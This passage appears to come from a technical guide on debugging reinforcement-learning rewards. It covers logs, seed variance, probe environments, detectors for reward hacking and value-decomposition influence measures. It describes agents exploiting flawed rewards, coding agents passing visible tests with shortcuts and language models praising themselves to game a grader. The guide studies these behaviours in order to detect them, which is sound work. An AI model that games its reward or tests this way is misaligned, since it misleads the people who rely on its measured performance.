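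A robot that learns to fall sooner to avoid step penalties can appear to be making progress in the log. If the untrained robot typically falls at step 30, its return starts at −40 and climbs to −15 as it learns to fall at step 5. The step penalty shrinks from −30 to −5 per episode, while the falling penalty stays at −10. The clearest signs of the problem are that the mean episode length drops from 30 to 5 steps and every episode still ends in a fall.

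The penalty for falling would have to exceed 199 to make surviving better than falling on the first step. The designer could instead add a survival bonus of 2, making each step worth +1, but this overcorrects. Surviving until the limit then earns 200, while reaching the goal at step 50 earns only 50, so the robot does best to stay away from the goal.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found the same trap with a simulated pendulum that should stay upright. When rewards were negative and the simulation stopped as soon as the pendulum tipped too far, tipping it over quickly became a false optimum. A penalty for termination or a survival bonus reduced the problem, but the study suggests non-negative rewards as the default because they avoid the need to balance such terms. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to perform acrobatics, gave a fallen character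 zero reward for the rest of the episode. This discourages falling when the character would otherwise have earned positive rewards, but in the walking example zero would be better than the reward for continuing.

Non-negative rewards suit balancing tasks better than goal-reaching tasks, because they also reward the agent for taking longer. Learning also converged more slowly on the pendulum task when the study used an exponential formula to produce non-negative rewards.

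Short episodes can also come from a bug in the learner. *DERAIL* (2020) notes that many imitation learning programs wrongly assign a value of zero to the state that ends an episode, which can push the agent towards ending early or carrying on as long as possible. It offers two small tasks that expose this bug, in which the agent can move back and forth between two states or step into a third that ends the episode. Every step gives +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so a correct learner should prolong the episode in the first and end it in the second. If a learner ends both early, it has a bug that changing the robot's reward won't fix.

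### What the minimum, mean and maximum leave out

Consider the task scores from two sets of five episodes:

- {0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1}
- {0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1}

Two policies' scores can have the same minimum of 0, mean of 0.5 and maximum of 1 even if one policy usually does half the task and the other usually does all of it or none. The first policy might need a stronger incentive to finish, and the second might need more practice from the starting conditions where it fails.

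Quantiles distinguish the two sets, since the 25th and 75th percentiles are both 0.5 in the first and are 0 and 1 in the second. They are useful for tracking the worse and better episodes throughout a run, because they take up little space and one unusual episode hardly changes them. A histogram shows more detail and is worth saving at a few checkpoints when the designer suspects two kinds of behaviour. It would show, for example, one cluster of episodes that end in the first second and another of episodes that last the full 20 seconds, with very few in between.

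None of these summaries keeps the order of the values. A task score that goes 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 over five checkpoints and one that goes 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 have the same minimum, mean, maximum and quantiles, although the first run learned and the second collapsed. EUREKA's feedback avoids this problem by listing the values at regular intervals as well as the three summary numbers. The final value alone can also hide problems earlier in training. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to run without breaking a speed limit. Three of the four safety methods they compared exceeded the permitted cost during training, although all four were within it at the end.

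The minimum and maximum returns also spread apart as the sample grows, because more episodes give more chances of an extreme result, as with the rare crashes in the previous section. For normally distributed returns, the average gap between the best and worst is about 3.1 standard deviations in a sample of 10 episodes, 5.0 in 100 and 6.5 in 1,000.

When a robot starts to fall more often, its episodes get shorter and each batch contains more of them. If episodes shorten from 1,000 steps to 100, a batch of 100,000 steps holds 1,000 episodes instead of 100. That alone could widen the gap between minimum and maximum by about 30%, relative to the standard deviation. A 5th percentile stays roughly where it is as the number of episodes grows, and becomes more precise. It still needs a reasonable number of episodes, since with 20 it depends almost entirely on the worst one or two.

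Averaging over training runs can hide just as much. Suppose five runs each jump suddenly from a success rate of 0 to 1, after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 million steps. Their mean rises by 0.2 every 2 million steps, which suggests gradual learning even though no run learned gradually. If the last two runs never succeed, the mean ends at 0.6, a success rate that none of the final policies has. With so few runs, it is usually best to plot each one as a separate line.

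### Telling a reward fault from a learner fault

Repeating the run with other seeds is a good first step. If every run settles into the same wrong behaviour, the reward is a likely cause. If some runs succeed and others fail, the reward allows success, and the cause is more likely to be exploration or the algorithm's settings. Neither result is conclusive, because a bug can make every run fail, and a reward that is hard to learn from can produce mixed results.

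Judging a reward takes more runs than one might expect. If a reward leads to success in 30% of runs, there is a 34% chance that three runs will all fail and a 3% chance that ten will.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Henderson and colleagues showed in 2018 that changing only the seed could produce learning curves that did not overlap. Results still vary with the seed, even with newer algorithms and faster simulators. Tomilin and colleagues ran 20 seeds on each of eight simulated tasks and measured the 95% confidence interval around the mean final score. On average, the interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With ten seeds, it was about ±5% on the easiest tasks and ±30% on the hardest.

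A small sample can also make results look more certain than they are. On two of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to agree. So three similar curves are weak evidence that a reward works reliably.

Running more evaluation episodes does little to reduce the variation between runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares a network with memory and one without on a grid task, and finds that most of this variation reflects real differences between the trained policies. Evaluating each run three times instead of once reduced the number of seeds needed to detect a gap of 5 percentage points only from 43 to 36. When each run was reduced to a verdict of "learned" or "did not learn", detecting the same gap took 369 seeds.

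Differences between seeds can be larger than the effect of the reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies with two reward objectives, using three seeds for each. On one measure of behaviour, the first objective gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the second gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Someone who had run only the third seed of each would have preferred the first objective, although its three-seed average is lower.

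A second step is to train the same learner on a reward known to work, ideally with the same robot. If this fails too, the new reward is probably not the main problem. If it succeeds, the learner can control the robot, so the new reward is more likely to be at fault. But the training settings may suit the older reward better. Ma and colleagues mention that their settings had been tuned to make the human-written rewards work well. One way to check is to multiply the whole new reward by a positive constant so that its typical size matches the old one's. This cannot change which policy is best, so if the robot now learns, the problem was how the learner handled the reward's scale.

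Very small tasks can test the learner more directly. AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning* recommends *probe environments*, which are so simple that the correct answer is known in advance. The simplest in AgileRL's *Probe Environments* has one situation, one action and a constant reward of 1, and the correct forecast of future reward is also 1. If a learner gets this wrong, there is no point in adjusting a robot's reward until the learner is fixed. *MDP Playground* provides toy tasks in which the designer can vary the delay, density and other features of the reward separately. This can show, for example, that a learner learns from rare rewards but not from delayed ones.

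The learner's internal measurements help too. Many algorithms train a *value function*, which forecasts the discounted return from each state. A common way to measure its accuracy is the explained variance,

1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G),

where G is the return that followed and V is the forecast. Suppose four returns are 0, 10, 0 and 10. Forecasts of 1, 9, 1 and 9 give an explained variance of 0.96, while a forecast of 5 every time gives 0. A value near zero means that the learner can't tell promising states from poor ones. This may be a learner fault, but it can also happen because the reward depends on something the policy can't observe, or because the returns are mostly luck.

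For a policy that chooses among separate actions, entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each action. With four equally likely actions it is 1.39, and with one action at 97% and the others at 1% each it is 0.17. Entropy normally falls as the policy learns. If it stays high while the return is flat, the learner is getting no usable signal, and Bouchoucha and colleagues list wrongly computed training targets or gradients as a possible cause. If it drops sharply while the task score is still low, the policy has probably stopped exploring too soon. Bouchoucha and colleagues attribute severe fluctuations to a learning rate that is too high.

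The strongest sign that the reward is at fault is a robot that does the wrong thing even though the value function forecasts well, entropy falls gradually, and the return rises in every run. The robot that learned to fall would probably show this pattern, since a return of about −15 is easy to forecast.

Automatic checks are better at finding learner faults than reward faults. Bouchoucha and colleagues tested RLExplorer on 12 real faults in programs from Stack Overflow, and it diagnosed 10. The faults included missing exploration, a wrong discount factor and a missing end state, and most of the programs were for the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart. None of the faults was a badly designed reward, so a run that passes all of these checks may still be learning the wrong behaviour.

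## Detecting reward hacking by comparing reward with task success

A simple way to look for reward hacking is to plot the training return beside a task score that is not used in training. If both rise, the reward is probably steering the policy towards the intended behaviour. If the return keeps rising while the task score stalls or falls, the policy has probably found a way to earn reward that the designer did not intend. The record of reward terms then shows which term accounts for the increase.

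The return alone can't reveal reward hacking, because training raises it whether or not the agent learns the intended task. A robot that stands still to collect a survival bonus can have the same return as one that runs well. *What Broke & Why*, which deals with language models, calls a separately computed held-out accuracy the only defence. That seems too strong, since a video would also show that the robot is standing still, but the designer does have to check something other than the return.

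### An agent that walks in circles

Wang and colleagues describe a reward, written by a language model, that paid 0.02 for every forward step on the 8×8 DoorKey grid. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the task only about 5% of the time. A simplified version of this task shows what can and can't be learned from the log. Every step earns the forward bonus, and the discount factor is 0.99. Finishing takes 50 steps and pays 10 on the last one, while circling continues until the time limit of 640 steps.

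With a bonus of 0.02, the plain sum of rewards is 10 + 50 × 0.02 = 11.0 for finishing and 640 × 0.02 = 12.8 for circling, so a log of undiscounted returns ranks circling higher. But the algorithm optimises the discounted return. For finishing, this is

10 × 0.99⁴⁹ + 0.02 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰)/(1 − 0.99) = 6.11 + 0.79 = 6.90,

and for circling it is 0.02 × (1 − 0.99⁶⁴⁰)/(1 − 0.99) = 2.00. The same calculation with a bonus of 0.12 gives a different ranking:

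| Bonus per step | Logged sum, finishing | Logged sum, circling | Discounted return, finishing | Discounted return, circling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 11.0 | 12.8 | 6.90 | 2.00 |
| 0.12 | 16.0 | 76.8 | 10.85 | 11.98 |

If an agent circles when the bonus is 0.02, the likely reason is that it has rarely reached the goal, and circling is the best behaviour it has found so far. Better exploration might solve the problem. With a bonus of 0.12, circling earns a higher discounted return than finishing, so a better learner would only circle more reliably. Circling earns the higher logged sum once the bonus exceeds about 0.017, but it earns the higher discounted return only above about 0.10. Between those values, a designer who relies on the logged sum would wrongly blame the reward for the circling, even though finishing earns the higher discounted return.

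Now suppose the policy can already finish reliably, and training continues with the bonus of 0.12. As the policy switches to circling, the log would pass through values like these:

| Success rate | Mean return | Part from the forward bonus | Part from finishing | Mean episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 31.2 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 198 |
| 0.5 | 46.4 | 41.4 | 5.0 | 345 |
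| 0 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 0 | 640 |

The return rises from 16 to 76.8 as success falls from 1 to 0. The forward bonus contributes 70.8 more than before and the finishing reward 10 less, which accounts for the whole gain of 60.8. This breakdown works for any reward that is a weighted sum.

It shows only where the reward came from, though. A survival bonus also grows when a robot learns to walk without falling, which is fine. The forward bonus is suspicious here because it grows while success falls.

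### Pan and colleagues' experiments with flawed rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was an early systematic study of how training reward and true reward diverge. It used nine proxy rewards across four simulated tasks. Some proxies gave the wrong weight to part of the true reward, some replaced the true reward with a different measure of the same idea, and one measured it in only part of the environment. The study trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. The main experiment varied the number of parameters in the policy network by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

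| Task | Proxy rewards tested | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling self-driving cars in traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Setting restrictions in a pandemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, self-driving cars had to join a highway from a ramp. The true reward favoured short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the cars behind slightly. Larger networks stopped the self-driving cars on the ramp, so the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did the average journey time, because the cars on the ramp were stuck. The results from smaller networks showed little sign of this change.

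Longer training could have a similar effect. In Riverraid, one proxy put too little weight on smooth movement. The proxy and the true reward both rose at first, but the true reward fell as training continued. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same pattern in a 2022 experiment with learned reward models, and notes that a single measurement at the end would have missed the divergence. The designer therefore needs the task score at many checkpoints, and the best policy may come from the middle of the run.

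A flawed proxy can look reasonable because it correlates with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 rollouts of each policy they checked. It was positive in nearly every environment, including ones where hacking occurred, though it was lower for trained policies than for early ones. The correlation is measured on the behaviour a policy currently produces, so it is weak evidence about strategies the policy has not found yet.

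They also tested whether a detector could find the bad policies without access to the true reward. At intervals during a rollout, the detector compared the probabilities that the unknown policy and a *trusted policy* gave to each action in the same situation. The trusted policy was usually a small network that people had checked and found acceptable. A large difference counted as a warning. One of the researchers had labelled 38 of the 74 policies in the test set as problematic.

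The results varied widely between tasks. Detectors are commonly scored by the chance that they give a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher warning score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%. One detector scored 88.9% on a traffic bottleneck but only 45.2% on the pandemic task. Another scored 88.1% on the pandemic task and 57.1% on one of the merging tasks. This is to be expected because a policy can differ from the trusted one by being better.

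Pan and colleagues also report F-1 scores, which combine *precision*, the share of warnings that are correct, with *recall*, the share of problems the detector finds. These scores overstate how well the detectors work. On one merging task, all three detectors scored 0.824, but seven of the ten policies were problematic, so flagging every policy would have earned the same score.

### Error rates of more recent detectors

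In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tested a combination of six detectors on simulated games, robots and grid tasks. Two of the detectors compare the training reward with a true objective, and the others flag unusual rewards, actions or scores, or tampering with the reward code. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found hacking in 21.3% of them. The combined detector had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%. A simple threshold on the ratio of training reward to true objective had a precision of only 42.3% and a recall of 65.1%.

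If these rates held across all the labelled episodes, the combined detector would catch about 375 of the 459 hacked episodes and raise about 100 false alarms. The simple ratio would catch about 300 and raise about 400 false alarms. Precision would be lower if hacking were rarer. If only 2% of episodes involved hacking and the combined detector had the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about one alarm in five would be correct. The detector may also perform worse on new tasks, because Shihab and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same labelled set, and a panel of experts had agreed on a true objective for every task.

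Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made it easier to tell when hacking began by planting a known flaw in the reward. They trained a language model on grades from another language model and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They logged the original grade and the bonus separately, like the two terms in the circling example. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of task and feature they tried.

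To decide when hacking began, they tracked the average contribution of the bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the rewarded feature. They smoothed both measures over five training steps and found the first step at which both passed their thresholds. They did this for 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. In one run, the 12 estimates fell within 4 steps of each other, while in another they were spread over 142 steps. When hacking develops gradually, its estimated starting point depends heavily on the thresholds.

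Several detectors then tried to find where hacking started, using the prompts, answers and, in most cases, total scores, but without seeing the bonus separately. The most accurate was an AI agent that compared early answers with late ones and ran its own calculations. It found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average and 82 at most. A simpler monitor that judged 16 training steps one at a time missed hacking in three of the six runs, with or without the total score. Every run contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

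A drop in task success can be a noisy sign of reward hacking. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems with some tests visible and others hidden, and flagged any program that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Three commercial agents each attempted 145 clearly specified problems. This method flagged nine programs in total, but human reviewers judged four of them to be honest attempts, each of which had failed only one hidden test. In three other cases, an agent used a shortcut that didn't solve the problem in general but still passed every hidden test. The study tested finished agents, but a task score used during training can also flag honest attempts and miss reward hacking.

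### Setting an alarm threshold

Wang and colleagues' alarm for grid tasks goes off if the mean reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 0.2 after a short training run, usually of 500 episodes. The rule is easy to apply, but its reward threshold depends on the reward's scale. Multiplying every reward by ten could trigger the alarm without changing the agent's behaviour. When Wang and colleagues tried success thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the best final results came from 0.2 on one task and 0.1 on another. They had at most five runs per setting, so this difference may be due to chance.

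A rule like this can also give false alarms early in learning, as Wang and colleagues found on some tasks. An agent that has learned to pick up the key but not to open the door collects a bonus without succeeding, which is what a useful intermediate reward should produce. One way to reduce these false alarms is to compare the total from each intermediate term with its total in a successful episode. With a forward bonus of 0.02, a direct route to the goal earns 1 point. An agent that earns 0.6 from the bonus without finishing may be making progress towards the goal, but one that earns 12.8 is not. A clumsy learner might wander for 100 steps and earn 2 points, so the threshold should be well above 1.

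Later in training, changes in the success rate are more useful than its level, but the designer first needs to know how much the measured rate varies by chance. If the true rate is 80% at two checkpoints and each evaluation covers 100 episodes, the measured rates will often differ by several percentage points, and the 95% range for the difference is about ±11 points. With 1,000 episodes each, it is about ±3.5 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends an uncertainty interval around the change, and warns that analysts who can adjust the statistic or threshold afterwards may do so until the problem disappears.

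The comparison should be with an average of several earlier checkpoints, not with the best one, which chance has probably inflated.

Repeated checks produce more false alarms. If each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 100 checks have a 99% chance of producing at least one. Requiring three alarms in a row reduces this to about 1%, but delays detection by at least two checks. The delay matters because hacking can develop quickly. Shihab and colleagues classify 24% of cases as sudden, with the change taking 10 to 20 episodes.

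Another option is to compare how fast the two curves are rising. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) divides the rate of progress on a held-out reward by the rate of progress on the training reward. A ratio that stays below 1 means the held-out reward is improving more slowly than the training reward. The ratio is informative only while the training reward is still changing, because otherwise the denominator is close to zero. It can also fall for harmless reasons. For example, a robot that already reaches its goal every time can still earn more reward by moving more smoothly, although its success rate can't rise further.

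The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. Shihab and colleagues estimate that a stricter threshold would raise their detector's precision to about 85–90% and lower its recall to 65–70%. The stricter threshold might be better if each alarm stops an expensive training run. If an alarm only prompts someone to watch a short video, it makes more sense to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer problems.

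It also helps to test the alarm on a run with a deliberate fault, such as the forward bonus of 0.12, and on a run known to be sound. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describes a check that never worked. A simulated humanoid was learning to lift one leg, and the program made the movement larger whenever the average joint error was below 0.25 radians. The check passed every time, with an average error of 0.06 to 0.07 radians, although the hip of the lifting leg missed its target by about 1 radian (59 degrees). Averaging the error over ten joints and the whole movement hid the failure. Bora argues that a check that always has the same result provides no information about competence, and the same applies to an alarm that has never gone off.

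### Hacks that leave the task score intact

With the bonus of 0.12, the circling agent could earn slightly more reward by circling for 639 steps and reaching the goal on the last step. Its success rate would then be 1, the same as for an agent that went straight to the goal. The episode length and the total bonus collected would reveal the circling, so both are worth checking even when success is high.

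Bora reports a similar problem with the humanoid's waist. After the designer removed the penalty on waist movement, the robot walked with its waist twisted to the 45-degree limit at every step. This policy had a reward of 27.4 and fell in 2.8% of cases, while a corrected policy had a reward of 25.7 and fell in 5.3%. Someone choosing by either measure would have picked the twisted gait. This is one robot in one simulator, but any joint the reward doesn't cover could drift in the same way. Logging how often each joint is at its limit would expose the problem.

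A task score can also share the reward's weakness. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments, the model that learned to praise itself on one task scored 23.7 on a strict test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, a general test graded by a language model, it scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the grader gave higher scores for some of the same features that the flawed reward had encouraged. A task score is therefore safer when it uses a different kind of measurement from the reward, where possible, and some failures will still need human judgement.

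The score may even record a success that the policy can't produce on its own. During training, a foot-height measure for Bora's humanoid reached 61–69% of its target, but without exploration noise the robot did not lift its foot at all. The noise had been tipping the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre of mass enough to count. Evaluating the policy without noise, and counting height only when the foot carried almost no weight, removed the false success.

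### When there is no task score

A designer who can't score the whole task can often check part of it. For example, a walking robot should stand still when the commanded speed is zero. Bora's tracking reward still gave 85% of its maximum at a drift of 0.2 metres per second, and a policy trained on it crept forward whenever it should have stood still. Logging the robot's speed under a zero command is an easy way to detect this. A failed check reveals a specific fault, though a robot that passes may still walk badly.

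Logging quantities that the reward should not change also helps. In Pan and colleagues' merging task, a better driving policy should not reduce the number of cars that leave the ramp, so a sharp fall in that number would have been a warning even without journey times. For other tasks, the designer might track how long a robot stands still or how often an agent revisits the same square. Values from an early checkpoint or a demonstration provide a baseline. A change from the baseline is a reason to look at the behaviour, but it may be harmless.

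Measuring only how far the policy has moved is less useful. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) criticises the common practice of tracking the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much a language model's output probabilities have changed from those of a reference model. The divergence treats all changes alike, so it can't distinguish improvement from hacking. The survey also describes a stress test that compares how much a grader's scores change when an answer's formatting is altered and when its meaning is damaged. If formatting accounts for the higher scores, the model is probably gaming the grader.

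The same idea works for a designed reward. Before any training, the designer can take a successful rollout, add useless steps to it and recalculate the return. In the grid task, circling for 100 steps before walking to the goal would lower the discounted return from 6.90 to 3.79 if the bonus is 0.02. With the bonus of 0.12, the return would rise from 10.85 to 11.58, which shows that the reward is faulty.

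Finally, reviewers can inspect a sample of episodes. If hacking affects 5% of episodes, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. If it affects 1%, the same chance requires a sample of 299. Hacked episodes often earn unusually high rewards, so a second sample from the highest-scoring episodes may find them sooner, but only the random sample gives a fair estimate of how common hacking is. Reviewers should include episodes from both early and late in training, because a shortcut may look normal until they see how much more common it has become.

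Reviewers should not know the reward or the training step, since either could influence their judgement. Wang, Hao and colleagues followed this rule when five of them independently rated 120 answers for signs of a known shortcut. They could choose "absent", "weak" or "dominant", and all five agreed on 71% of the answers. Nearly all disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. Agreement would probably be lower if reviewers did not know which shortcut to look for.

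## Measuring which reward terms drive the policy's choices

A reward term can supply most of the return and still have no effect on what the policy does. Suppose a walking robot earns a survival bonus of 1 per step, and it will stay upright whether it takes a long stride or a short one. With γ = 0.99, the bonus adds about 100 to the return over a long episode in both cases. If the long stride leads to 6 points of future progress and the short one to 5, the bonus cancels out and the choice depends only on the 1-point difference in progress.

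A reward term drives a decision only if its future total depends on the action the policy takes now. For example, a bonus for staying upright matters a great deal at the edge of a pit, where one stride keeps the robot upright and the other ends the episode. A log of the terms' weights and sums doesn't contain this information.

### Splitting the forecast of future reward

The *Q-function*, Q(s,a), is the expected discounted return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy π. Unlike a value function, which gives one forecast per state, it gives a forecast for each action in a state, so we can use it to compare actions.

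When the reward is a weighted sum of terms, the Q-function is too:

Q(s,a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(sₜ,aₜ)]

= Σᵢ wᵢ E[Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ,aₜ)]

= Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s,a).

The first line writes the reward as a weighted sum of its terms. The second swaps the order of the sums and uses the linearity of expectation, which means the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even if the terms are correlated. Each Qᵢ is a forecast of the future total of one term. Learning these forecasts separately is called *value decomposition*.

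The derivation requires every Qᵢ to describe the same policy, and some methods break this condition. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues examined an earlier method called HRA, which trains each forecast towards

rᵢ + γ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′,a′).

This target is computed as if the agent will act only to maximise term i from the next step onwards. In a small grid world, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure worth 15 points and kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Its gold forecast was computed as if it would later collect some gold, and its treasure forecast as if it would still get the treasure. The sum of the two forecasts was higher for waiting than for taking the treasure, because taking the treasure would end the episode.

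To fix this, Juozapaitis and colleagues first found the action a⁺ with the highest total forecast in the next state, then trained each term's forecast towards rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′,a⁺). They proved this method converges to the correct forecasts for the best policy when a table stores a separate value for every state and action. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in the grid world their network version matched the exact values almost perfectly.

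### SAC-D

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended value decomposition to robots with continuous actions such as joint torques. Their recipe applies to many actor-critic methods that learn a Q-function:

1. Give the Q-network one output for each reward term.
2. Train each output with the algorithm's usual update, but use only that term's reward.
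3. Add up the weighted outputs, and adjust the policy to increase the total.

They applied it to soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous control, and called the result SAC-D. SAC also gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly, which keeps it exploring, and SAC-D treats this bonus as one more reward term.

The plain version of SAC-D performed significantly worse than SAC, partly because of how SAC avoids over-optimistic forecasts. SAC trains two Q-networks and uses the lower forecast. If SAC-D does this separately for each reward term, it can mix outputs from the two networks and produce a total lower than either network's. For example, suppose one network forecasts 10 for progress and −4 for energy, a total of 6, and the other forecasts 8 and −1, a total of 7. The separate minimums are 8 and −4, which add up to 4. MacGlashan and colleagues instead used all the outputs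 of whichever network had the lower total, the first one in this example.

The other fix changed how the shared network is trained. All the outputs use the same inner layers, so a large error in one term's forecast can spoil the others. A method called CAGrad adjusts how much each term contributes to an update, so that the term that benefits least still improves as much as possible. The problem was worst in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose episodes rarely end early. Those rare endings produced huge forecasting errors, and SAC-D without CAGrad did much worse than SAC. The gap was much smaller on a version of Ant that never ended early.

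With both repairs, SAC-D slightly outperformed SAC on average over eight simulated tasks, though its scores varied more. MacGlashan and colleagues do not claim that decomposition generally improves learning. Decomposition also slows training. On one task, SAC completed 174 training steps per second, SAC-D 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad 26.

### Influence

MacGlashan and colleagues also introduced *influence*, a measure of how much a policy's choice of action would change without a given reward term. Ideally, the designer would find the best policy with the full reward and the best policy without term i, then measure the distance between their actions in each state. This would require solving the problem again for every term.

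They therefore made two approximations. The first keeps the current policy's forecasts and compares the action that maximises Q with the action that maximises Q without term i. Finding these maxima is still difficult when an action consists of many continuous numbers, so the second approximation compares a single small step of improvement from the current action a:

Iᵢ(s) = λ‖∇ₐQ(s,a) − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ(s,a)‖.

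Here Q₋ᵢ is the total forecast without term i, λ is the step size, and ∇ₐ is the gradient with respect to the action, not the policy's parameters. Since Q − Q₋ᵢ is just wᵢQᵢ, the formula simplifies to

Iᵢ(s) = λ‖wᵢ∇ₐQᵢ(s,a)‖.

A term's influence is thus a constant times how steeply its weighted forecast changes with the action. Dividing this by the total influence of all terms cancels the constant and gives the term's share.

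Take a state with one action number a, currently 0, and three forecasts with weights of 1:

- Q₁ = 100
- Q₂ = −(a − 1)²
- Q₃ = −½(a + 1)²

The three terms have slopes of 0, 2 and −1 at a = 0, so their shares of influence are 0, 2/3 and 1/3. The term worth 100 has no influence because it is the same for every action. Q₂ pulls the action up twice as strongly as Q₃ pulls it down, so the next update will raise a.

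The measure becomes less informative once the policy has found the best action. The total forecast has slope 1 − 3a, so it peaks at a = 1/3. Q₂ has slope 4/3 there and Q₃ has slope −4/3, so each gets a share of one half. But removing Q₂ would move the best action from 1/3 to −1, a distance of 4/3, while removing Q₃ would move it to 1, a distance of 2/3. The gradient formula therefore no longer shows that Q₂ matters twice as much, although comparing the maxima directly still would.

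This happens whenever only two terms vary with the action, because their gradients must cancel at a smooth maximum. With more terms the shares can differ, but none can exceed one half, since the others must balance it. A share of 80% in a trained agent therefore suggests that the policy has not settled at such a maximum. It might still be learning, or its action might be at a physical limit, where the gradients need not cancel. SAC's bonus for randomness can also shift the action away from the maximum of the other terms.

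The shares also depend on how the designer divides the reward into terms. If a fourth term in the example had a slope of 1 at a = 0, its share would be 1/4. Merging Q₂ and Q₃ would produce a single term with a slope of 2 − 1 = 1, which would raise the fourth term's share to 1/2 without changing the agent's behaviour. Shares are therefore comparable between runs only if the runs use the same terms.

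### Diagnoses in two simulated tasks

Lunar Lander is a simulation in which a spacecraft must land softly on a pad. Its reward function gives a positive reward for landing, penalises crashes and fuel use, and has shaping terms for position, speed, angle and leg contact. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the forecast for each term with the reward that followed. Most forecasts were accurate, but the landing forecast stayed flat after touchdown, while the true discounted value rose as the landing reward got closer in time.

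The forecasts were inaccurate because the agent couldn't tell whether the landing reward was one step away or thirty. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before giving this reward, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait. MacGlashan and colleagues added an observation that counts the steps since the lander stopped moving. Over the last 25 steps of successful landings, the correlation between forecast and outcome rose from 0.52 to 0.996, and the typical error fell from 5.6 to 1.1. The test measured only forecast accuracy, so it doesn't show that the lander flew better.

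On average across ten training runs, crashing had a high share of the influence at first, which then fell, as one would expect if the agent learned early to avoid crashes. The landing reward had little effect on early decisions. The shaping terms for position, angle and speed kept large shares throughout, which MacGlashan and colleagues read as a possible over-reliance on shaping. Several other terms never had much influence, so they may be unnecessary or may need more attention.

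Juozapaitis and colleagues found the same pattern with different algorithms. Near the landing pad, where they expected the crash penalty to matter most, the terms for speed and distance to the pad determined the action. They considered this a warning, since the designer wants safe landings and not high shaping rewards. But a lander also avoids crashing by slowing down near the ground, so the shaping terms may be directing it towards the right behaviour.

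Potential-based shaping is a useful benchmark because its discounted total normally depends only on the starting state, as the first section explained. With accurate forecasts, a potential-based term therefore has no influence. If a shaping term has a large influence in a trained agent, either the term can change which behaviour is best or its forecast is wrong.

In Bipedal Walker Hardcore, a two-legged robot has to cross a course with pits and obstacles. A robot that moves at random is far more likely to fall than to walk forward. Early in training, the fall penalty had more influence than the reward for forward progress, and the forecast of progress was close to zero. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that the penalty was suppressing exploration, because a robot can avoid falling by standing still.

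They tested this by starting the weight of the fall penalty at 0.01 and raising it to 1 during training. These robots made significantly more progress early on than those with a constant weight of 1. This supports the diagnosis better than the influence curve alone, though a smaller penalty may also have made the forecasts easier to learn. Value decomposition makes such a change convenient because the weights are outside the separate forecasts, so a new weight affects the next policy update while the fall forecast keeps the same scale. SAC-D eventually learned to walk with the constant weight too, so the gain was mainly in faster learning.

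Influence can also help explain a single episode. In one run on the same course, forward progress dominated except at two points, which an average over the whole episode would have hidden. At one, the robot was about to fall into a pit, and the fall penalty dominated until it regained its balance. At the other, the robot was stuck at an obstacle, and the fall penalty stayed dominant because the robot could not advance but could still avoid falling. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that the robot may need more exploration there.

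### Explaining one choice between two actions

When a policy chooses from a short list of actions, the designer can compare two of them directly. Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract one action's forecasts from the other's, term by term, and call the result a *reward-difference explanation*. Here are some invented forecasts for a lander that can fire its main engine or do nothing:

| Reward term | Fire engine | Do nothing | Difference |
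|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | −4 | −10 | +6 |
| Position | −3 | −8 | +5 |
| Crash | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| Angle | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| Fuel | −5 | −2 | −3 |
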